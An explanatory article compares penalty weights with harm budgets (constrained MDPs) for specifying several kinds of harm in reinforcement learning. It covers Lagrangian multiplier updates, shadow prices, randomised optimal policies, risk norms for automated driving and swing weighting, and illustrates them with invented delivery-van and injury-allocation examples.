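# Budgets or penalty weights: specifying several kinds of harm at once

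## What a harm budget and a penalty weight each say

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. It can do harm while pursuing the score, often of more than one kind. For example, a delivery vehicle can endanger both pedestrians and the drivers behind it. A designer has two standard ways to account for these harms. The first is to multiply the amount of each harm by a number, called a penalty weight, and subtract the total from the score. The second is to leave the score unchanged and set a limit, called a budget, on how much of each harm may occur. Either way, someone has to choose a number for each kind of harm, and a number that makes sense as a weight will usually make no sense as a budget.

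Budgets of this sort are older than modern machine learning. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind computer and communication networks whose operators want the highest average reward while keeping the average of some cost, such as the frequency of system crashes, under a hard limit. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers the general case, in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. The framework is still known by the book's title, usually shortened to CMDP. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the behaviour of video-game characters, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO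 for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to language models, maximising helpfulness while limiting harmfulness.

### Reward, cost and policy

The underlying model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A reward function R assigns each state and action a number that measures progress on the task. For each kind of harm k, a cost function C_k assigns each state and action a number that measures how much of that harm occurs. The designer keeps these costs separate from the reward.

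A policy π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It may be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, or random, giving each action a probability. The environment can also be random, so a designer compares policies by their expected totals. J_R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and J_k(π) is its expected cost of kind k. Many authors discount these totals, multiplying a reward or cost t steps in the future by γ^t for some γ below 1. Others take an average per step or per kilometre. The choice changes the units of every weight and budget, so a number set for one convention cannot be carried over to another.

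### An invented example: the delivery van

This example uses made-up figures for a delivery van with four possible policies. The reward is deliveries per day. The two harms are close calls with pedestrians (P) and close calls in which the vehicle behind nearly runs into the van (R), both counted per 1,000 km.

| Policy (invented) | Deliveries per day | Pedestrian close calls (P) per 1,000 km | Rear-end close calls (R) per 1,000 km |
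|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Early-braking | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Late-braking | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Slow | 50 | 3 | 3 |

The two harms trade off because braking affects both pedestrians ahead of the van and drivers behind it. Under Early-braking, the van slows as soon as someone near the kerb might step out. This gives pedestrians a wide margin, but many of the stops turn out to be unnecessary, and the driver behind has no reason to expect them. Under Late-braking, the van waits until somebody is actually in the road, which surprises the driver behind less often but leaves the pedestrian less room. Slow keeps both harm figures fairly low but makes half as many deliveries as Fast. No policy has the lowest figure for both harms.

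The van can also mix policies by drawing one at random before each trip. We assume that the delivery and close-call rates then average in proportion to the draws, so a van that draws Fast for half its trips and Slow for half makes 75 deliveries per day, with 6.5 pedestrian and 3.5 rear-end close calls per 1,000 km.

### Two formulations

With K kinds of harm, the designer who uses penalty weights chooses K numbers w_1, …, w_K and asks for the policy that solves

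maximise J_R(π) − Σ_k w_k J_k(π).

The designer who uses budgets chooses K numbers d_1, …, d_K and asks for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k = 1, …, K.

For the van, the first problem is to maximise deliveries minus w_P times P minus w_R times R. The second problem, the CMDP, is to maximise deliveries while keeping P no higher than d_P and R no higher than d_R.

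A pair of weights sets the exchange rates among the two harms and deliveries. If w_P is 3 and w_R is 1, then one pedestrian close call per 1,000 km counts as much as three deliveries per day or three rear-end close calls per 1,000 km. The designer has therefore accepted up to three more rear-end close calls to avoid one involving a pedestrian. The weights don't set how many close calls of either kind will happen. That depends on which policies the van has and how they perform on its streets, and the designer finds out only after solving the problem.

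When designers set a pair of budgets, they fix the amounts of harm allowed. A limit on pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km means the same thing whatever the van's policies are like, but it doesn't specify how many lost deliveries or extra rear-end close calls are worth accepting to meet it. If the van moves to a district with twice as many people on foot, its rates of exchange stay the same under the old weights, and its close calls probably rise. The old budgets would keep close calls within the limits, provided some policy can still meet them, but the number of deliveries lost would change.

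In an example from Roy and colleagues, an agent must reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. In the constrained version, the designer enters these requirements directly as limits: at most 10% of the time looking away, 1% on forbidden terrain and 1% out of energy. In the weighted version, the reward loses w_not-looking whenever the agent looks away, w_in-lava whenever it is on forbidden terrain and w_no-energy whenever it has run out of energy. The percentages don't appear in this reward, so the designer has to find three weights that happen to produce them. The agent ignores the requirements if the weights are too low and is distracted from the goal if they are too high.

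*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the general case for limits. A limit is in the units of the thing it limits, so an outsider can read it and check whether a system complies, whereas a weight has no clear meaning outside the problem for which someone tuned it. The paper restricts this argument to requirements that are not negotiable. For a harm that should be discouraged but has no natural boundary, it regards a penalty as the better description, since a hard limit would impose an arbitrary one. Another advantage of weights is that they apply to every unit of harm, whereas a budget gives no incentive to reduce a harm that is already within its limit. If the van can make one more delivery by using up the rest of its pedestrian budget, the solution to the constrained problem is to make that delivery.

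### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The usual methods for solving a CMDP in machine learning turn the budgets into weights and let the training procedure find the values. They start from a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ_k λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k), with every λ_k ≥ 0.

Each λ_k is the Lagrange multiplier for budget k. The task is to find the policy that maximizes L when the multipliers are chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds budget k, J_k(π) − d_k is positive, so L falls to minus infinity as λ_k grows, and the policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within all its budgets, every such difference is zero or negative. L is then smallest when the multiplier of any budget not fully used is zero, which leaves J_R(π). The best policy is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the budgets.

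For any fixed set of multipliers the terms λ_k d_k are constants. They do not affect which policy is best, so the inner problem is exactly the weighted-sum problem with λ_k in place of w_k. This is convenient, because any ordinary reinforcement-learning method can solve it. The procedure that Roy and colleagues describe alternates between the policy and the multipliers:

1. Start with some value for each multiplier, often zero.
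2. Improve the policy for a while on the combined reward R − Σ_k λ_k C_k.
3. Run the policy and estimate each expected cost J_k.
4. Replace each λ_k by λ_k + η (J_k − d_k), where η is a small step size, and set the result to zero if it comes out negative.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until policy and multipliers settle.

If the policy exceeds budget k, step 4 raises λ_k, and that harm counts more in the next round of training. If the policy is under budget, λ_k falls, and the task or the other harms can count for more. In the language-model study's plot, the multiplier climbs at first because the model starts above its harm threshold, then declines once the model drops below it. When the experimenters loosened the threshold, the model's helpfulness score rose and its harmlessness score fell.

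The designer still has to choose the step size η, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that it plays a different role from a fixed weight. The step size controls how strongly training pushes towards the stated limits, whereas a fixed weight determines which trade-off training aims for, so a badly chosen weight can mean solving the wrong problem. In a classification task with a limit on how the predictions divide between classes, they found satisfactory results over a much wider range of step sizes than of fixed weights. The extra computing time was small in the two settings they timed, about 5% in one and under 2% in the other.

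Standard updates can still overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a modified version, shows this on a toy problem where the constrained quantity is very sensitive to changes in the policy. How often this matters in practice seems to vary. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, ran the plain update on a simulated factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget, choosing each day how much to produce and whether to use cheap dirty energy or expensive clean energy. Over ten runs, the multiplier rose from zero to about 1.40 and stayed there with almost no overshoot. Without a budget, the learned policy emitted a discounted total of 99.08 tons of carbon dioxide; with a budget of 31.35 tons, the average fell to 28.44. That average has a standard error of 3.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons across runs,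 so some of the ten runs very probably ended above the limit.

### Shadow prices

At the solution, the multipliers carry information that the designer did not put in. Write V* for the highest reward attainable within the budgets. Under mild conditions, the main one being that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget, the multiplier at the optimum satisfies

∂V*/∂d_k = λ_k*.

λ_k* is the reward gained by loosening budget k by one unit, which economists call a shadow price. Rawat could compute it exactly for the factory because the problem is small enough to solve as a linear program. This method uses Altman's result, in which the unknowns are the shares of discounted time that the system spends in each combination of state and action. The exact shadow price was 1.20, so permission to emit one more ton would add about 1.20 to the factory's profit. The learned multiplier of 1.40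 was about a sixth too high, so shadow prices estimated from a training run call for some care.

A budget with slack at the optimum has a shadow price of zero, because loosening it changes nothing. A budget is binding if it is fully used and loosening it would raise the reward. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the shadow price is a slope, so it predicts the effect of small changes only. It also cautions that, with several constraints, each price describes the effect of moving one limit while the others stay fixed.

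Practitioners use these figures to explain past decisions and to guide future limits. *CLAUSE* (2025) trains a question-answering system under separate budgets for the size of the graph it searches, delay and the amount of text it consumes. It interprets each multiplier as the accuracy gained from one more unit of that resource. *Next Best Action* (2026), which allocates a company's spending on customer incentives, treats the multiplier on the overall spending limit as the return on the next dollar and presents the full set of multipliers as an auditable rationale for the allocation.

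When budgets limit harms instead of dollars, their shadow prices imply a trade-off rate between the harms, which the budgets themselves leave open. Suppose both of the van's budgets bind. Then λ_P* is the number of deliveries given up for the last unit of pedestrian safety, λ_R* is the same for rear-end safety, and the ratio λ_P*/λ_R* is the trade-off rate. Whoever set the budgets has in effect accepted that rate, perhaps without having thought about it, and may find it indefensible on seeing it. A designer who started from weights chose the rate deliberately and is instead surprised by the resulting number of close calls.

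According to Ramirez and colleagues, if the problem is convex (roughly, if blending two solutions never does worse than the average of the two) and the penalty weights equal the optimal multipliers from the budget problem, then the constrained solution is also a best solution of the weighted problem. The weighted problem may have other best solutions, however, so a designer who solves the budget problem once and reuses its multipliers as fixed weights may not get the constrained solution back.

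### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. With budgets, this is no longer true in general, because deterministic policies produce only a finite set of separate outcomes. The van has four such policies, which give four pairs of close-call rates, and a budget will usually fall somewhere between them. A van limited to one of these policies would have to leave part of its budget unused.

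Beutler and Ross worked out the case of a single limit by following the best policy as the multiplier rises from zero. They proved that its reward and its cost can then only fall or stay level. With a finite list of deterministic policies the cost comes down in jumps, and the budget d typically lies inside one of them. At the multiplier where the jump happens, two policies tie on reward minus λ times cost. One has a cost J_high above the budget, the other a cost J_low below it. Neither is the answer alone, but a random mix of them is. If the system draws once at the start of each run, it should draw the costlier policy with probability

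q = (d − J_low) / (J_high − J_low),

which brings the expected cost to exactly d. Beutler and Ross's own version tosses a biased coin at every step instead of once per run, and the bias then needs a separate calculation.

The tie also explains why using a multiplier as a fixed weight can fail to select the mix of policies that fits the budget. At that weight, both policies and every mix of them have the same weighted score. In some problems, no weight reaches the constrained solution. Rawat's factory shows a mild form of this failure. The exact solution randomises between dirty and clean energy in one state, uses the whole carbon budget and returns 186.4. The learning algorithm found a deterministic approximation that returned 178.4 on average, although part of that gap comes from cutting the simulated runs short.

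Each additional budget requires at most one more policy in the mix. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that when M budgets can be met together, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions, counted over all states, than a deterministic policy. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, state the result in terms of mixtures. With M budgets, a mix of at most M + 1 deterministic policies is enough, and they can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes the same kind of solution as one random draw at the start, which is how the van chooses its policy for each trip. With two budgets, the van needs at most three of its four policies.

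The gain from mixing can be worthwhile. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tests route-finding with a limit on the probability of contact in a busy picking zone. At limits of 0.20 and 0.10, the algorithm, which in effect alternates between routes, had an expected travel cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for the best single deterministic policy within the limit. The contact rate met the limit on average, but individual instances could exceed it.

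That qualification applies to every budget defined on an expected cost, with or without a random draw. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes also checking each action while the system runs, using a threshold that depends on how much of the budget and how much time remain. Randomising makes the problem easier to see. If the van's mix includes Fast, pedestrians face 10 close calls per 1,000 km on the trips for which it draws Fast, even if the average over all trips is well under the limit.

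## Deciding which harms get a number of their own

In the invented delivery van example, the harms were already sorted into two kinds, close calls with pedestrians (P) and close calls with the vehicle behind (R). A designer starting from scratch has to choose the kinds of harm before setting any weight or budget. The van's designer could have grouped all close calls together, separated children from adults, or counted injuries instead. These choices change what a set of budgets permits, even when the numbers stay the same.

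The types should cover every harm and should not overlap. A harm that belongs to no type uses no budget and incurs no penalty, so training will push the system towards it whenever it helps with the task. If two types overlap, an event that falls under both draws on two budgets or incurs two penalties, and the designer can lose track of how much it counts.

A designer can easily leave out a harm. Suppose the van's designer ignores rear-end close calls because the law usually blames the driver behind. With a budget of 2 pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km, the van then uses Early-braking for every trip, which has the most rear-end close calls of the four invented policies. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers but is never blamed for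 them. They want manufacturers to beat human drivers on total crashes as well as at-fault crashes.

Practice varies on which collisions to count. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The method excludes collisions that result from other people's misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. Whether a rear-end crash after a sudden stop counts would then depend on someone's judgement of whether the system could have prevented it.

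### What to count, and in what unit

Technical standards commonly define harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) propose widening the definition to include violations of other values, such as mobility and legality. A designer who adopts the wider definition should check whether the reward already covers any of the new costs. The van's reward already counts deliveries, so a separate cost for slow deliveries would count the same loss twice.

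For physical harm, *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough* gives as an example the probability of a death or serious injury per hour of driving, a measure that experts, authorities and the public can all follow. If the limit is set per hour rather than per kilometre, a van that halves its speed is allowed twice as much harm on the same route, because the trip takes twice as long.

Injuries also need a scale. Car-safety researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues estimate the probability of injuries at level 3 or higher and at level 5 or higher in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*. Werling and colleagues also use nested levels: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. They do so because the probability of an injury that is light or worse only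 rises with impact speed, whereas the probability of an injury that is only light eventually falls as more injuries become severe or fatal.

Nesting also prevents a vehicle from meeting its budgets by hitting people harder. If the levels are separate, a vehicle that has exceeded its budget for light injuries but has room in its budget for severe ones could get back within the limits by making some of the light injuries severe. With nested levels, a severe injury still counts as "light or worse". Subtracting one level's count from another's recovers the separate counts. A designer who attaches penalty weights to nested levels has to remember that each death incurs all three penalties.

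### Splitting and merging types

Suppose the invented van has one budget of 10 close calls of any kind per 1,000 km. Early-braking and Late-braking both use exactly 10 and make 90 deliveries a day, and so does every mix of the two. Unlike separate budgets, this single budget doesn't determine whether pedestrians or following drivers face most of the danger.

| Budgets per 1,000 km (invented) | Best policy | Deliveries per day | P | R |
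|---|---|---|---|---|
| P + R at most 10 | Early-braking, Late-braking or any mix of them | 90 | 2 to 8 | 8 to 2 |
| P at most 5, R at most 5 | Early-braking on half of trips, Late-braking on the rest | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| P at most 3, R at most 7 | Early-braking on five trips in six, Late-braking on the rest | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| P at most 10, R at most 10 | Fast | 100 | 10 | 4 |

If the new budgets add up to the old one, splitting can only narrow the choice of policies, because any policy that meets both new budgets also meets the old one. Here that doesn't reduce deliveries, though in other problems it may. If the designer instead gives each part the full old limit, splitting loosens the constraint. Fast then complies, and total close calls rise from 10 to 14.

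Splitting a harm into two parts matters less with penalty weights than with budgets. If both parts keep the old weight, the total penalty and the best policy stay the same. The split matters only if someone then gives the parts different weights, though splitting can itself influence the weights people choose.

### The Quantitative Risk Norm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes a scheme of this kind for automated driving. It is an alternative to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Under that standard, engineers list the hazards a malfunction could create, combine them with the situations in which they could cause an accident, and write safety requirements for the combinations that carry too much risk.

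Warg and colleagues argue that this does not suit a driverless vehicle. The vehicle can meet a virtually infinite number of situations, and how often it meets each one depends on its own decisions. For example, a vehicle instructed to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable will plan ahead and rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². An analysis that takes the frequency of emergencies as an input therefore risks being circular.

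Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) explain in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* why a list of incidents and their consequences can be complete. Categories of loss event (accidents and near-accidents) do not depend on how engineers build the system, so a designer can add a category for all "other" losses. It is much harder to be sure that a list of hazards is complete. Werling and colleagues, who start from hazard scenarios, know of no method that can claim to find all of them. Losses in the "other" category count against a limit, but the category does not help anyone foresee them, and someone still has to estimate how often they will happen.

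The norm takes four steps to build:

1. Divide consequences by severity into classes, and set a maximum frequency for each class. Warg and colleagues include classes for "quality", such as scaring a pedestrian or damaging bodywork, as well as classes for injuries and deaths.
2. Divide incidents into types so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one. Most types combine what the vehicle hits, or nearly hits, with a range of speeds. Others cover incidents that the vehicle induces between other road users.
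3. Estimate what share of each incident type ends in each consequence class.
4. Give each incident type a maximum frequency, and check the total for every class.

Write f_k for the maximum frequency of incident type k, a_jk for the share of those incidents that end in class j, and F_j for the limit on that class. The vehicle meets the norm if

Σ_k a_jk f_k ≤ F_j for every class j.

Each f_k then becomes a requirement on the vehicle, and incidents of type k are counted with a cost that is 1 when one happens and 0 otherwise. One of the paper's requirements is that collisions under 10 km/h with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, happen less often than a stated frequency.

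Warg and colleagues propose two tests for how finely to divide incidents into types. First, engineers must be able to show what each type contributes to each class. A boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it, but separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h is probably too fine. Second, engineers must be able to design for the distinction, so separating side impacts from frontal ones helps only if the vehicle can act on the difference.

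### A worked allocation

This example uses invented limits of 10 light injuries, 4 moderate injuries and 1.5 deaths per million hours of driving. The vehicle has two types of collision with pedestrians. Of the low-speed collisions, 70% cause a light injury and 30% a moderate one, a split that Warg and colleagues use as an illustration. Of the faster collisions, 20% cause a light injury, 50% a moderate one and 30% a death.

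The first proposal allows 10 low-speed and 4 faster collisions. The low-speed ones produce 7 light and 3 moderate injuries. The faster ones add 0.8 light injuries, 2 moderate injuries and 1.2 deaths. The total of 5 moderate injuries exceeds the limit of 4, so the proposal fails, even though light injuries and deaths are below their limits.

| Low-speed collisions allowed (invented) | Faster collisions allowed | Light injuries (limit 10) | Moderate injuries (limit 4) | Deaths (limit 1.5) | Meets the norm? |
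|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 13 | 0 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | Yes |

Either cutting low-speed collisions to 6 or cutting faster collisions to 2 solves the problem. The second option means 0.6 fewer deaths, 2.4 more light injuries and 0.2 more moderate injuries per million hours than the first. Most people would probably prefer it on those figures alone, but it might require the vehicle to drive much more slowly, while a cheap extra sensor might reduce low-speed collisions. The inequality doesn't determine which option to choose. An allocation with no deaths satisfies it, and so does one with 1.5, so whoever picks between them is making a value judgement, even if the choice looks like an engineering detail.

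The shares also depend on collision speed. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues use S-shaped risk curves, in which the probability of serious injury rises with collision speed. One of Warg and colleagues' types covers everything from 10 to 70 km/h. If the collisions within it shift from 20 km/h towards 60 km/h without becoming more frequent, the 30% share of deaths will be too low, and the vehicle can exceed its limit on deaths while meeting its requirement on collisions.

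Warg and colleagues acknowledge that explicit limits on casualties may be controversial, since they amount to permission to kill and injure a certain number of people per hour of operation. They reply that current standards also accept casualties but leave the numbers implicit, which can hide weaknesses. Under ISO 26262, for example, a safety goal receives an integrity level, and the software elements that serve the goal inherit it. Thousands of elements could each meet the level while their combined chance of failure far exceeded what the standard was meant to allow. With a numerical limit, engineers would have to add up the elements' contributions. This reply seems good as far as consistency goes, but it doesn't help in choosing the limits, a question Warg and colleagues deliberately leave open.

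### Dividing the budget by speed or by hazard

Later work defines narrower incident types. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) set limits for pedestrian collisions by impact speed, which they use as a stand-in for severity. They allow one collision per 100,000 hours at impact speeds below 10 km/h. The limit falls tenfold with each faster 10 km/h band, reaching one per billion hours above 40 km/h.

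These limits also cap the vehicle's speed. In their example, a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path once every 10,000 hours on urban roads with a 70 km/h limit. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at between 10 and 20 km/h after braking. Such impacts would occur once every 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours, five times as often as the norm allows. The vehicle has to drive slower, or its engineers have to reduce the 5% chance to 1%.

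Werling and colleagues divide the budget by hazard. They first require the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at every injury level, with a safety margin. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 750 light injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, so the limit for severe injuries and deaths combined is 150 before the margin is applied. They then give each hazard scenario a provisional share of the total.

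- A tree falls between the vehicle and the one ahead about six times in a billion hours. If the vehicle never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the result is 0.6 severe injuries, or 0.4% of the ceiling. They accept this risk without any countermeasure.
- A stopped car partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. Without a reaction, and with one collision in ten fatal, this would kill someone every 500 hours. They allow the scenario one death per billion hours, so the vehicle may fail to react at most once in two million encounters. They conclude that the vehicle needs redundant sensors.
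- An automatic lane change would need a failure rate that looks unrealistic for the planned sensors. They advise dropping the feature.

Engineers can change the shares during development as they learn how well the system handles each scenario, but the limits for the injury levels are fixed. Changing the shares lets the team focus its effort where it reduces risk most efficiently. But because the shares can change, they do not guarantee the people exposed to a given scenario a fixed limit on their risk from it.

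A single number per scenario may not be enough. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests driving models and records the threshold for each scenario at which errors in the planned path first exceed a 15% budget. Stop signals and overtaking have similar thresholds, but errors at stop signals are severe much more often. The paper therefore specifies each scenario by both its threshold and its rate of high-severity errors.

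Other work building on the norm checks it while the vehicle is driving. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) studies a case much like the invented van's, in which a jaywalker steps out in front of an automated car that may have another vehicle close behind. If nobody is following, the car may brake harder, so it is better at avoiding the jaywalker. Braking strength also affects how fast the car may drive while still meeting the norm. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach and reports safety benefits in simulation from setting limits at several injury levels.

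### Who bears the harm inside one budget

Under any of these schemes, a vehicle can meet every limit while the harm falls on a few people. Warg and colleagues describe a vehicle with a low overall rate of deaths in which every victim is a child, because engineers found collisions with children harder to avoid than those with adults. They think this would hardly be acceptable, and they warn that defining incident types involves ethical choices. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote another researcher's case of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which people might reject even though it saves a net 900 lives.

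A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, cited by Koopman and Widen, recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. In a budget, this adds a limit for each group, at or below the group's present level of risk. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren also mention limits on the transfer of harm, and on harm in specific situations, as possible additions to a limit on total risk. The limits need not be equal, as Junietz, Steininger and Winner concluded from the risks people accept in other fields that the acceptable level varies with the group involved.

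Choosing which groups should have a limit is harder. Koopman and Widen's examples include road workers, cyclists, older people, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. Warg and colleagues would not give pedestrians with haemophilia their own incident type, because engineers could not turn that type into a requirement on the vehicle's perception. That is reasonable for a requirement on sensors, but a limit on outcomes doesn't need the vehicle to recognise who belongs to a group. Investigators can find out after a crash whether the victim had a disability, and a designer could respond with indirect measures, such as lower speeds near hospitals.

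The more serious obstacle is that deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a group's risk has changed. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. If a group suffers a tenth of those deaths, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill one member of the group about every 740 million miles, and it would take several such deaths to show whether the group's risk had gone up or down. Dividing people into smaller groups makes the wait longer. Minor crashes are common enough to compare much sooner, but Koopman and Widen caution that it is not yet known how accurately such crashes predict deaths.

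## Setting a penalty weight for each harm

A designer who has listed the harms and chosen to use penalty weights can set the weights in six steps. The last three usually have to be repeated.

1. State the trade-off rates between harms. For the invented van, the designer might accept three extra rear-end close calls to avoid one with a pedestrian.
2. Price one harm against the task. If one rear-end close call per 1,000 km is worth one delivery a day, then w_R is 1 and the trade-off rate makes w_P 3.
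3. Convert the weights into the units that the training procedure uses.
4. Train a policy on the reward minus the weighted costs.
5. Measure how much of each harm the policy causes.
6. Revise the rates or the price if those amounts are unacceptable.

With K harms, the first step needs only K − 1 rates, because the others follow by multiplication. Asking for a few more takes little effort and helps check whether the answers are consistent.

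With weights of 3 and 1, Fast scores 100 − 30 − 4 = 66, Early-braking 76, Late-braking 64 and Slow 38. The van should therefore learn Early-braking, which has 8 rear-end close calls per 1,000 km, twice as many as Fast. A designer who thinks that is too many will raise w_R, but the van will keep braking early until w_R passes 3. It will then switch to Late-braking, which reduces rear-end close calls from 8 to 2 but increases pedestrian close calls from 2 to 8. Changing a weight can easily have no effect or far too large an effect.

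The van's weights apply to close calls per 1,000 km, but a learning algorithm usually subtracts a penalty each time an event happens, so the weights need to be converted. If the van drives 200 km a day, one close call per 1,000 km is 0.2 per day. A weight of 3 therefore becomes a penalty of 15 deliveries for each pedestrian close call, and a weight of 1 becomes a penalty of 5 for each rear-end one. If a designer entered 3 and 1 as the penalties per event, they would be a fifth of the intended size, and the van would learn the Fast policy. The conversion assumes that every policy covers the same distance each day.

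### Swing weighting

Decision analysts, who help organisations compare options on several criteria, set weights using a method called swing weighting. Each criterion's weight is the value of moving it from its worst level to its best level. This is more precise than saying how important each harm is in general, as people often do when asked about weights.

The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated 2024) describes a simple version of swing weighting. On each criterion, the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100, with the others in between. A group decides which criterion's swing from worst to best matters most and gives it 100 points. It then compares every other swing with that one, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor,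 2009) gives the method's formula for an option's total value, Σ_i w_i v_i, where v_i is the option's score on criterion i and w_i is that criterion's share of all the points.

The designer calculates each penalty weight by dividing the criterion's points by the size of its swing. The table shows this calculation for the van, using invented points.

| Quantity (invented) | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit | Weight in deliveries |
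|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per day | 50 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian close calls per 1,000 km | 10 | 2 | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| Rear-end close calls per 1,000 km | 8 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 2.5 |

The answers imply a weight of 5 for a close call with a pedestrian and 2.5 for a rear-end close call, a trade-off rate of two rear-end close calls for one with a pedestrian. Early-braking is again the best policy, with a score of 60 against 45 for Late-braking.

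Suppose better sensors reduce the worst pedestrian figure from 10 to 4. The swing is then only 2 close calls, and at 10 points each it should get 20 points. A designer who still gives it 80, because pedestrians are as important as ever, has unintentionally made one pedestrian close call count as much as 20 deliveries instead of 5. The government guidance makes the same point with the example of buying a family car. Safety may be very important to the buyer, but it should have little weight in the choice if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. Parnell and Trainor go further and argue that a weight based on importance alone has no mathematical definition.

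The method is common in medicine. According to *The application of multi-criteria decision analysis*, a review of studies that assess the value of medicines, 18 of 22 studies weighing benefits against risks used it. Patients can use it too. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, people with diabetes ranked seven swings in the features of glucose monitors and then gave each one points relative to the first. If they gave a lower-ranked swing more points than a higher-ranked one, they were asked to confirm their answer.

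Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. In the government's worked example, with four options scored on four criteria, the first option leads the second by 85 to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. A designer can run the same check on policies that have already been trained, since re-scoring them takes almost no compute.

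In machine learning, nobody knows the best and worst levels before training some policies. One rough way to find them is to train one policy for the reward alone and a separate policy to minimise each harm. The range need not be exact, as long as people judge the swing they are shown. Fixed weights also have a more basic limitation. They treat the tenth close call as exactly as bad as the first, and they penalise each harm at the same rate however much of the others there is. If people's answers about one harm depend on the level of another, no set of weights will represent them well.

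### When no weight gives the intended solution

A designer who states every rate correctly may still not get the intended policy. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a small example they adapted. The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes the loss cos x while keeping the cost sin x at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. As x rises, the loss falls and the cost rises, so the best choice is x = arcsin ε, where the cost reaches the limit. If ε is 0.6, the cost is 0.6 and the loss is 0.8.

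The weighted version is to minimise

cos x + c sin x

for some fixed weight c. The second derivative of this total is −cos x − c sin x, which is never positive in the range. The curve is therefore a hump, and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost is 1 and the limit has had no effect. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where there is no cost at all but the loss is as large as it can be. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No weight produces anything in between.

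Using the optimal Lagrange multiplier as the weight c doesn't help. It equals ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.75 when ε is 0.6. With c = 0.75, the weighted total is 0.75 at x = π/2, 1 at x = 0 and 1.25 at the constrained solution, so the intended answer is the worst point in the range.

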